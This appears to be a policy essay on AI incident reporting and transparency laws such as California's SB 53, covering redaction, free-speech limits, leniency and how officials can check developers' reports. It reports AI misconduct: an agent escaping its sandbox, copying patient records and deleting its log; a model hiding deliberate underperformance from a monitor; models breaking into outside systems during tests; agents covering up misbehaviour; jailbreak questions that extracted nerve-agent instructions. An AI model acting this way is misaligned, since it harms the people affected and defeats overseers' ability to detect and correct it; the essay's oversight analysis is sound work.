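SB 53 sets up a reporting form with four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Cruise's account of the Nissan was short and plain too. A better first report might read:

> On June 3 an agent we were testing escaped from its test environment and copied 4,000 patient records from Lakeside Hospital. It then deleted part of its own log. The hospital told us on August 20. An automatic alert had flagged the traffic on June 4, but nobody read it. We have shut down the agent. We do not know whether it copied records from anyone else, or what was in the deleted part of the log. Lines 210 to 460 of the attached log show the copying.

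The developer states the worst known facts first, in words. It names the victim, gives the dates of both the missed alert and the discovery, and directs the official to the relevant part of the log. It also lists what it doesn't know, so the official won't mistake a gap in its knowledge for good news.

The follow-up should come within two weeks and answer each question the first report left open, or explain why the developer still can't. The developer should then send updates until it has answered them all. The EU code requires an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The developer should also explain the cause, search its records for similar incidents and state how many it found.

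An AI incident also raises the question of whether training rewarded the behavior. When OpenAI's model downloaded the hospital data, the automatic grader marked some of its answers correct. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that a model whose cheating goes unnoticed is rewarded for it and becomes more likely to cheat again. A developer that shuts down one agent but keeps the same grader may therefore produce more agents like it.

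A correction should quote the statement that was wrong or incomplete, give the right facts, and state when the developer learned them and whether they change its conclusions. SB 53 provides only that a developer "may" amend its incident report when it learns more, and that "may" should be "must". Cruise could have written in its ten-day report: "Our report of October 3 left out that the car dragged the woman about 20 feet after hitting her. Our staff knew this when we filed it." The company should then have sent the same two sentences to every official it had briefed and every reporter who had seen the shorter video.

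## Limits: secrecy, free speech and the incentive not to look

Some facts that an honest report must include are dangerous to publish. If our developer publishes the follow-up questions that it used in April to get nerve-agent instructions out of its model, anyone can try them. A full description of its safeguards could help a thief, and rivals might copy its testing methods. A disclosure law has to allow some secrecy without giving developers a new way to mislead.

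### What SB 53 lets a developer keep secret

California's SB 53 allows a developer to redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A developer that does so must describe "the character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

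California's Public Records Act lets anyone ask for a state agency's documents, but incident reports and the summaries on internal models are exempt. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff who need them. From 2027 it must also report on incidents every year, but only in anonymous, combined form.

Trade associations objected to these rules in a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They argued that developers should be exempt from disclosing any confidential information, rather than having to justify each redaction. They also warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries from the state. That worry is reasonable, because California's Attorney General has failed to protect confidential filings before. His office used to collect the names of charities' major donors in confidence,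 and during a lawsuit the charities found nearly 2,000 of the forms on its public website.

The letter supports its warning by citing *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had commissioned. The report recommends handling details of specific vulnerabilities carefully and notifying the companies that can fix them before disclosing them more widely. That is a good reason to delay publication, but not to withhold the details from the state.

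A regulator can also reduce the danger by asking for less detail. An official needs to know that 31 attempts succeeded, what kind of question worked and whether a chemist thought the instructions were usable, but doesn't need to keep the nerve agent recipes on a government server. If the official doubts the chemist's assessment, he can send an expert to read the answers at the developer's office.

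An AI law should state in advance which trade secrets the regulator may release. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government might owe a company compensation for revealing secrets it had promised to keep, but owed nothing for data the company had submitted knowing that officials could publish it.

### How a redaction can mislead

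Suppose our developer publishes this:

> In March our testers tried 400 times to get instructions for a nerve agent and never succeeded. [Two sentences removed to protect public safety. They describe questions our testers added later.]

The first missing sentence lists the questions. The second is "With these questions, the testers succeeded in 31 of 100 attempts." The bracketed note is accurate, and the developer has a good reason to hide the questions. But a reader will assume the missing text is only technical detail, so the note is a half-truth.

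The developer should have removed the questions and left the result. If it believes even the number would encourage attackers, it could write "Later tests gave worse results, which we have reported to the state." If it can't safely publish that either, it should also remove the sentence about March, because a company shouldn't publish a reassuring claim without the qualification it needs.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements has no exception for redacted documents, so California could probably sue over this passage. The developer would reply that its statement was reasonable because the law allowed the redaction. Drafters should rule out that defence by providing that a permitted redaction doesn't excuse a misleading implication in the remaining text.

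Someone also has to compare the redacted version with the original. SB 53 gives the state no express right to see the original. An earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General ask for it. The Attorney General can still subpoena it, but needs some reason to investigate first. A simpler rule would make developers send the state the full text on the day they publish the redacted one, leaving out only material as dangerous as the recipes.

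### What the First Amendment allows

In the United States, a law that makes a company publish something regulates the company's speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three tests that courts use. The court's choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show |
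|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

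The most lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a half-truth. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might owe court costs, which many people would not distinguish from fees. The Court held that Ohio could discipline him for the omission.

The Court made the test harder to use in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required some pregnancy centers that opposed abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is not an "uncontroversial" topic. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have since struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A developer could make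 the same argument about catastrophic risk from AI, on which experts also disagree.

Two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are more worrying for SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a law requiring social media companies to report on how they handled hate speech, misinformation and similar categories. It decided that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, but suggested that a state could make companies disclose their existing policies. In the other case, the court objected that a law requiring online services to assess the risks their products posed to children would make businesses "opine on" those risks.

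The companies in those cases had to judge whether other people's words and pictures were harmful, which could lead to censorship. A report on catastrophic risk also contains opinions about danger, but our developer has to report whether its own product can help someone make a nerve agent.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The Ninth Circuit is now considering xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they train on. xAI argues that the law is unconstitutional compelled speech. On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test,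 and warned that xAI might still win later.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. AB 2013 remains in force while the appeal is pending.

The effect on safety reports depends on the court's reasons. xAI also argues that the law is too vague and takes its trade secrets, and a ruling on either ground would probably leave SB 53 alone. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling on compelled speech could endanger SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Not all free-speech advocates want that result. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a summary of its brief to the court, argues that transparency laws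 help people make informed decisions as citizens as well as consumers.

### Why a confidential report is different

Requiring a company to report confidentially to the state is different from making it deliver a message to the public. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. relied partly on this difference when it rejected an investment manager's objection to reporting its holdings to the SEC. The difference also matters for bans on misleading statements. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, but the main opinion distinguished those lies from lies to federal officials, which the government may punish. SB 53's ban is therefore safer from a First Amendment challenge when it applies to a filing than when it applies to an executive's newspaper article about the future of AI.

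Courts have not settled how far this protects confidential reports. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California, relies on a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about Oregon's law on reporting drug prices. The court recognized that a test designed for advertising fits poorly when companies write reports "out of legal obligation, not economic motivation". But it still linked commercial speech to the terms of a possible sale. A drug's price is such a term, whereas a confidential test of a model that isn't for sale gives customers no information.

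Confidentiality also didn't save the law on risks to children or California's demand for charities' donor lists, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2021 partly because the state collected far more names than it used. That case was about freedom of association, but a developer would surely cite it against a demand for every test log.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements in public disclosures. This seems to conflict with requiring a developer to give the basis for its risk rating and the views of staff who disagree. The conflict is smaller if the law covers only judgements the developer has already made, because the rating a safety team gave and the number of members who dissented are facts about what happened inside the company. SB 53 mostly works this way, since large developers choose their own danger thresholds and summarize their own assessments.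 A drafter should put the public and confidential duties in separate sections, so that a court could strike down one and leave the other.

### Whether developers will stop looking

A company that must report every bad result may decide not to look for one. In a 2012 paper on product risks, the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell modeled this problem. They found that compulsory disclosure gives consumers more of what companies know, but companies learn less because they have less reason to test their products when they can't hide bad results.

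Suppose a test costs our developer $1 million. It has an 80 percent chance of a clean result, which would bring in $5 million of extra sales, and a 20 percent chance of a bad one, which would delay the release at a cost of $50 million if the developer reported it. If the developer is allowed to hide a bad result, the test is worth $3 million on average (80 percent of $5 million, less the cost of the test). If it must report whatever it finds, the test loses $7 million on average, so it doesn't run the test.

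A legislature can change the answer by requiring the test and fining a developer more than $7 million for skipping it. SB 53's maximum of $1 million would be too low. The fine wouldn't have to be much higher than $7 million, though, because a blank answer on a form is easy to detect. (The example leaves out the developer's own wish to avoid a disaster, which may be reason enough to test.)

American chemicals law shows what can happen without a duty to test. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to report evidence of substantial risks, but regulators generally had to show that a chemical might be dangerous, or that people were widely exposed to it, before they could order tests. By 2005 they had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were on the market when reviews began in 1979. The reporting duty can't fully explain the lack of testing, because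 testing is also expensive.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require any particular test. Anthropic argued in its letter supporting SB 53 that without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. SB 53 gives large developers the same duty to disclose, but a developer that promises few tests in its framework can still save money and have less to report.

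Developers may also write less down. Pao and colleagues describe how the court in the investors' suit over Cruise compared the company's public statements with the regulatory record. The differences were enough to let investors pursue a claim that Cruise had knowingly misled them. A lawyer might conclude from this that keeping fewer records is safer, but Pao and colleagues recommend that companies document the basis for each claim before making it. The law should require developers to keep the logs of every safety test, including abandoned tests, and let a court assume that missing results were bad unless the developer can explain the loss.

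### What aviation and environmental law show about leniency

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a ridge near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Many didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation in some other way, it waives the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years.

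Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since filed more than two million reports. Nobody can separate the system's effect on crashes from that of better planes and training, but people report more when they trust the recipient. An AI law could give a similar channel to an engineer who forgot to pass on the April results. A body that can't fine anyone should run the channel, and using it shouldn't excuse the company from filing its own report.

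Companies respond to leniency too. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered to cap penalties at $1 million per company if chemical companies handed over evidence of substantial risks that they had failed to report. They turned in more than 10,000 studies and reports. Some of these companies had misunderstood what they had to report, but regulators would probably not have found most of the material on their own.

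The EPA waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days and fixes it. The company must still pay back any significant gain from the violation, and repeated or seriously harmful violations don't qualify. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in 2011 that companies which reported themselves later improved their compliance, though companies that volunteer may already be more conscientious.

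Leniency can also let a company leave a danger in place. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA under a voluntary program that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 planes, but it kept flying them with an FAA supervisor's consent. It later paid a $7.5 million penalty. An AI developer should get leniency only if it deals with the danger, for instance by switching off a feature it had wrongly reported as safe. Leniency should cover careless reporting errors, while a bad test result reported on time should carry no fine.

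### When lawyers run the tests

A developer might try to keep bad test results secret by having its lawyers order the tests. American law protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and often documents prepared for a lawsuit. But in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege covers what employees tell a company's lawyers, not the underlying facts. Tax officials couldn't read employees' answers to a lawyer's questionnaire about payments to foreign officials, but they could ask the employees the same questions. Similarly, if an engineer tells a lawyer that a model can attack a power grid, the message may be privileged, but the privilege doesn't cover the fact that the model can do this.

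Hiring an investigator through a law firm doesn't always keep the findings secret. The bank Capital One did this after a data breach in 2019 and claimed that the investigator's report was privileged. A court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit.

Such rulings can discourage companies from fully documenting cyberattacks. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a full report or recommend improvements, so that an opponent will have nothing to obtain. A company that follows this advice may not learn how to prevent the next attack.

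If the law requires a safety test and a written record of it, a developer can hardly claim that it produced the record only for a lawsuit. The law should state that these records are not privileged. For other documents, lawmakers could adapt a federal rule that lets banks show privileged material to their regulators without losing the privilege against anyone else. A state could not guarantee this protection in federal court, where federal privilege rules usually apply to federal claims. A developer that still withholds a document should have to identify its date, author and subject, and report any facts in it that the disclosure duty covers.

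## Checking a report against other records

An official who can't yet see a developer's test logs can still check its report against other documents. Developers publish many promises about what they will do, and these show what a report should contain. Suppose our developer's safety framework promises that testers will always ask follow-up questions. An official who reads about the 400 attempts in March can then request the results of tests that included follow-up questions, even if he has never heard of the April tests.

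An examiner who has only documents can work in five steps:

1. List everything the developer promised to do or publish for this model, and everything the law requires in the report. Copy the exact words, with their date and any conditions.
2. Next to each item, copy the passage in the report that deals with it.
3. Flag every item that has no passage, or whose passage covers less than the promise did.
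4. Compare the report with its own earlier versions, with the report on the previous model and with earlier versions of the framework.
5. Compare it with what the developer told other regulators, investors and the public.

Each flag is a question for the developer rather than a finding, because many gaps have innocent explanations.

A developer's promises may be spread across two frameworks. Gallagher says Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the voluntary policy's promise to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. The official should list the promises in both documents and note which are legally binding and which version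 of each document applied when the model came out.

Officials need saved copies to compare versions of a report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) logs six changes that the company made in the card's first four weeks. The log is good practice, but one entry records that OpenAI removed a chart "to reduce confusion", and later readers can't see what the chart showed. OpenAI also renamed a measure from "undermining evaluation validity" in its previous card to "oversight gaming". The company explains the change, but an official who searched only for the old name would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had dropped the measure.

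### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires for such a model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the framework requires these safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

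The promise is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" are in the neighboring column, which describes the risks.

OpenAI's reading is possible. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the risk that a model will get around OpenAI's own controls is the one that depends on autonomy, so a reader could apply the condition in one column to the other. But a second table already lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. The cybersecurity row would add very little if it had the same condition.

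An outside analysis from before the dispute also supports the Midas Project's reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, interpreted the row as "probably" requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

OpenAI concedes in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it monitors internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards. It has no robust test of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. However, the card's introduction states that OpenAI is "activating the associated safeguards". A reader who knew the framework and stopped reading there would think that these included the safeguards against misalignment.

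In the card, OpenAI also handles two uncertainties differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. It could not properly measure autonomy either, but there it relied on a lack of evidence that the model was autonomous enough. The passage on autonomy gives no reason for the difference. Elsewhere, the card reports that US government testers saw the model keep making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. That doesn't prove long-range autonomy, but an official should ask how OpenAI weighed it.

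OpenAI was more confident when it spoke to the press than it was in the card. It wrote in the card that it did "not yet have evidence" of long-range autonomy, but its spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had "confirmed" the results of the substitute tests.

Together, the documents favor the Midas Project's reading of the framework, though not conclusively. They also show that the safeguard applies to internal use, so any breach would lie in OpenAI's own use of the model, not in its public release. The card describes monitoring "all internal Codex usage", which suggests large-scale use, but it doesn't give the number of users. Only drafts and messages from 2025 could show whether OpenAI had always meant to require autonomy as well.

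It is even less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. SB 53 had been in force for five weeks, and OpenAI had not yet published the framework it now designates for that law. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

A law could prevent such disputes by giving an unclear promise the meaning that a reasonable outside reader would give it, until the developer amends it. Developers might respond by promising less, so the rule would work best alongside a list of promises that every framework must include.

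### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). In September, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not assigned any of the framework's risk tiers in the system cards it had published since May 28. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) lists the cards for a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. The complaint focused on loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53.

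Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to assign every new model a tier from one to three in each of four categories, but OpenAI committed to less. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews the tiers when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It also promised to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, but it did not expressly promise to publish any tier. One of the four categories has no tiers.

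A reader can still work out the tier for two categories because OpenAI copied much of the wording from its older Preparedness Framework. The table compares the new framework with the card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Category | Tiers in the new framework | What OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra | Tier a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework | Tier 3 |
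| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | "High" for biological and chemical weapons | Tier 2, for those two kinds of weapon |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No tier | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Many test results, but no tier | None |

The complaint is therefore strongest on loss of control. The Astra card has long sections on alignment and on how well OpenAI can monitor the model, so Forlini goes too far in writing that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the four categories. But a reader can't find OpenAI's overall judgement.

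Two competent officials could easily disagree about whether Astra's test results put it in Tier 2 for loss of control. One criterion for that tier is that the model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught it less than 11 percent of the time. The same monitor caught the previous model almost every time. But in a test of sabotage, a monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught it in nearly every case.

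The documents don't show whether OpenAI assigned Astra a tier for loss of control. If it did, SB 53 arguably required it to publish the tier, since large developers must summarize the results of their risk assessments. If it did not, it needs to explain how it reviewed the tiers before accepting the risk, or why doing so was not "appropriate and practicable". An official could ask OpenAI whether it assigned a tier, on what date and on what evidence.

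He should also ask which document OpenAI counts as its transparency report for Astra. The framework equates a "Safety and Security Model Report" with California's transparency report and says that OpenAI "also" publishes details in system cards. If the report and the system card are separate documents, the tier may be in the one the Midas Project didn't have.

By contrast, OpenAI clearly promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings under the older framework with each frontier model release, and it kept that promise in the Astra card.

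Listing all the promises can also reveal some that nobody has complained about. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that is Critical in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Astra was the first model OpenAI released at that level. The company reports that it strengthened its safeguards and paused work that didn't comply with them. An official should ask when OpenAI specified the safeguards the framework required, or whether a later version replaced the requirement.

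### Published drug trials and the FDA's files

The best evidence that comparing records works comes from medicine. Before testing a drug for approval, a company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what it will measure and how it will analyze the results. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues compared the agency's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published. The study covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

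| FDA's view of the trial | Number | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as positive, against the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have thought that 48 of 51 antidepressant trials (94 percent) had succeeded. The FDA judged that 38 of 74 had (51 percent). The drugs did work better than placebos on average, but the published articles made the effect look 32 percent larger than the FDA's data did. For individual drugs, the exaggeration ranged from 11 to 69 percent.

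Turner and his colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them, but they could still show that the published record was misleading. When they repeated the exercise in 2022 with four newer drugs, journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive. That was a big improvement, though still fewer than half. Laws requiring companies to register trials publicly may have helped.

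The comparison worked because the FDA had a complete list of the trials. No AI regulator has a similar list of safety tests, so an official who compares two of a developer's reports may be seeing only the results the developer chose to include. An AI law could fix much of this by requiring developers to file a short list before each round of testing, giving each test's purpose, main measure and danger threshold. The list would not need to include dangerous details. If our developer had filed one before April, the missing results would have been obvious.

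### What developers tell investors

Courts also compare records. In *Shamoon v. GM*, the investors' suit over Cruise, the court compared the company's public account of the crash with the regulatory record, and its claim of "Level 4" driving with the engineering standard for that term. Pao and colleagues explain that Cruise argued "Level 4" meant the same as "fully driverless", but the court disagreed. Under the standard, a Level 4 car must handle all the driving within its operating area without relying on a person to take over, and evidence can show whether a car does that.

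In its March 2025 ruling, the court had to decide only whether the investors' allegations, if true, would support a claim, not whether Cruise had deceived anyone. The ruling shows that differences between records can be enough to start a lawsuit, and Turner's study shows that they can prove a pattern.

AI developers are producing more records of this kind. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so securities law now covers what it tells investors, including half-truths about safety. An examiner can already compare its registration statement with its reports to regulators. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by advocacy groups against five AI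 companies.

This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models is low, because a very unlikely event can still do enormous harm. Companies also have good reason to make their warnings to investors sound grave, since a warning is a defence if things go wrong, while in advertising they have the opposite incentive. Differences in tone therefore mean little compared with differences in fact. If a developer told investors that its model did most of the company's research but told the state that internal use was limited, at least one of those statements would need correcting.

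Differences in scope are easy to miss. Pao and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who tells investors that the company has robust incident reporting across all its AI systems, when the procedure in its transparency report covers only one family of models. They advise companies to check their statements for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", and an official can search for the same words.

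Two statements can contradict each other only if they concern the same activity. In its suit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company assured the public that its experiments were under constant oversight. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI had written that its internal monitoring worked after the fact and could not prevent harm. The card is about internal use of a coding tool, while the assurances concerned experiments. An official would have to ask whether the same monitoring covered both before concluding that the statements were inconsistent.

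### Warning signs in the wording

Language itself gives only weak signs of dishonesty. For a 2012 paper, David Larcker and Anastasia Zakolyukina studied nearly 30,000 calls between executives and investors, using later corrections to the companies' accounts to identify the deceptive calls. Their models, which counted words of various kinds, did 6 to 16 percent better than guessing. In 2015, Valerie Hauch and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found that most differences between the language of liars and truth-tellers were small.

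Newer software has not solved the problem. In 2023 Riccardo Loconte and colleagues trained a language model to recognize lies. It was right about 80 percent of the time on the types of statement it had trained on, but did little better than chance on a type it hadn't seen. A regulator has no large collection of safety reports proven to be misleading on which to train a model. These studies are also mostly about lies rather than half-truths, and lawyers may have rewritten a safety report several times.

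Words that narrow a claim can show an official what to check. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI says its monitoring covers internal use with "standard scaffolds", the usual software that connects the model to its tools. An official should ask how much internal use involves other software. The answer may reveal no problem, but the question is specific and easy to answer.

### Using language models to compare documents

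A language model can read thousands of pages and list the promises in them, so it can do much of the first three steps. It is less reliable at judging whether something is wrong.

Two studies from 2025 tested how well AI finds errors and contradictions in documents. Guijin Son and colleagues gave models 83 scientific papers containing 91 serious errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21 percent of the errors. Only 6 percent of the problems it reported were among the 91, though some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded. Sina Semnani and colleagues tested whether software could find facts in Wikipedia that contradict other facts there. Given a contradicted fact and a sound one, the best automatic system would pick out the contradicted one about 75 percent of the time. Experienced editors found 65 percent more contradictions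 in the same time when they used the researchers' tool than when they worked without it.

Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what a regulator could achieve now. The regulator should test its own system by planting contradictions in old reports and counting how many the system finds.

False alarms would still be common, because most statements in a report don't conflict with other records. Suppose 10 of a report's 1,000 statements conflict with another record, and the system catches 80 percent of the conflicts but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other statements. It would produce 8 correct flags and about 50 false ones. At ten minutes each, an official could check all 58 in under ten hours, far less time than checking all 1,000 statements would take. But if the official fined the developer for every flag without checking, the fine would be wrong about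 six times out of seven.

The regulator should use models from at least two companies, so that a developer's own model is never the only one checking its report. Developers can also run similar software before they file. Doing so will remove many honest mistakes, but a developer that wants to mislead could keep rewriting its report until the software found no problems.

### What no comparison of documents can find

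Comparing two statements can show that they conflict, but not which is true. If a developer gives the same wrong figure to the state, investors and the public, there is no conflict to find. Companies that use one vocabulary everywhere, as Pao and colleagues advise, will have fewer accidental conflicts, but their statements won't necessarily be more accurate.

The procedure also depends on what the developer promised, since a developer that promises almost nothing will rarely break a promise. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that the company had followed it, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to comply with.

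None of the five steps can uncover facts that have never left the company. The engineer who found that the model could attack a power grid mentioned it only in a chat message. The developer had not promised a test for it in any framework, discussed it in an earlier report, or told investors about it, so an official could compare every public document the developer had written and still not learn of it.

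## Getting behind the report: records, outside evaluators and employees

An official can learn of the engineer's message about the power grid only by getting information that the developer hasn't published. The easiest way to start is with a written question, and the answer will often show which records to demand next.

### Questions that leave little room for evasion

The wording of a question affects how much people admit. For a 2018 paper, Julia Minson, Eric VanEpps, Jeremy Yip and Maurice Schweitzer had people play the seller of a used iPod that had crashed twice. When the buyer asked a general question about the device, 8 percent mentioned the crashes. When the question assumed that there were no problems, 61 percent did. When the buyer asked what problems the iPod had, 89 percent did. An official should therefore write as though there is bad news to report:

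> 1. How many times has anyone obtained usable instructions for a chemical weapon from any version of this model? Count every test, including those you abandoned.
> 2. What are the most dangerous things anyone at the company has seen the model do, in tests or in other work?
> 3. Whom did you ask and which records did you search before answering?
> 4. Which parts of these questions have you not answered, and why?

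Our developer could not truthfully answer "none" to the first question. The second covers the power grid matter, even though the official has never heard of it. The answer to the third would show whether the developer asked only its chemists. The last makes it harder for the developer to answer a slightly different question from the one asked, as Samuel Bronston did when asked about his Swiss bank accounts.

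Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine the developer for an incomplete answer. California's Attorney General can send written questions and subpoenas during an investigation, but may have to go to court if the company resists, as he says OpenAI did. An official can write the questions in perhaps a day, but they won't uncover facts that the person answering doesn't know. If nobody passed on the engineer's message, the developer could sincerely reply that it knew of nothing else.

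An official should therefore combine written answers with other evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, got answers to more than two dozen written questions when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). For a review the year before, METR also interviewed key employees and read existing internal documents. Such documents are especially useful because nobody wrote them for a reviewer.

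### Demanding the records

Article 91 and the California Attorney General's subpoenas both cover documents as well as answers. The official should ask for test logs, the incident register, internal messages about dangerous abilities, and drafts of the report. If an early draft mentioned the April tests, he can ask who removed the reference. The developer has to do most of the work, because it has to find everything.

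Sometimes a company discovers a problem while gathering records that an outsider has requested. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

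Records can also have gaps that searching them won't reveal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where people rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. An official who read only the filters' logs would have seen nothing wrong, because the filters never processed this traffic. The official would have found the gap by comparing the total number of exchanges with the number the filters had checked.

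An AI agent may also tamper with the evidence. In October 2026, METR warned in its *Updates* that AI systems are starting to cover up their misbehavior, and recommended protecting monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. A drafter could require developers to keep a copy of each log where neither the agents nor the staff who run them can change it.

### How many log entries to check

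Suppose the developer wrongly left 5 percent of the million entries in its log out of its reports. If an official picks 60 entries at random and checks whether any were wrongly left out, the chance that he finds none is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent. He therefore has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

The same sample is much less useful when omissions are rarer:

| Share of entries wrongly left out | Chance that 60 random entries include at least one | Entries needed for a 95 percent chance |
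|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | About 60 |
| 1% | 45% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 6% | About 3,000 |

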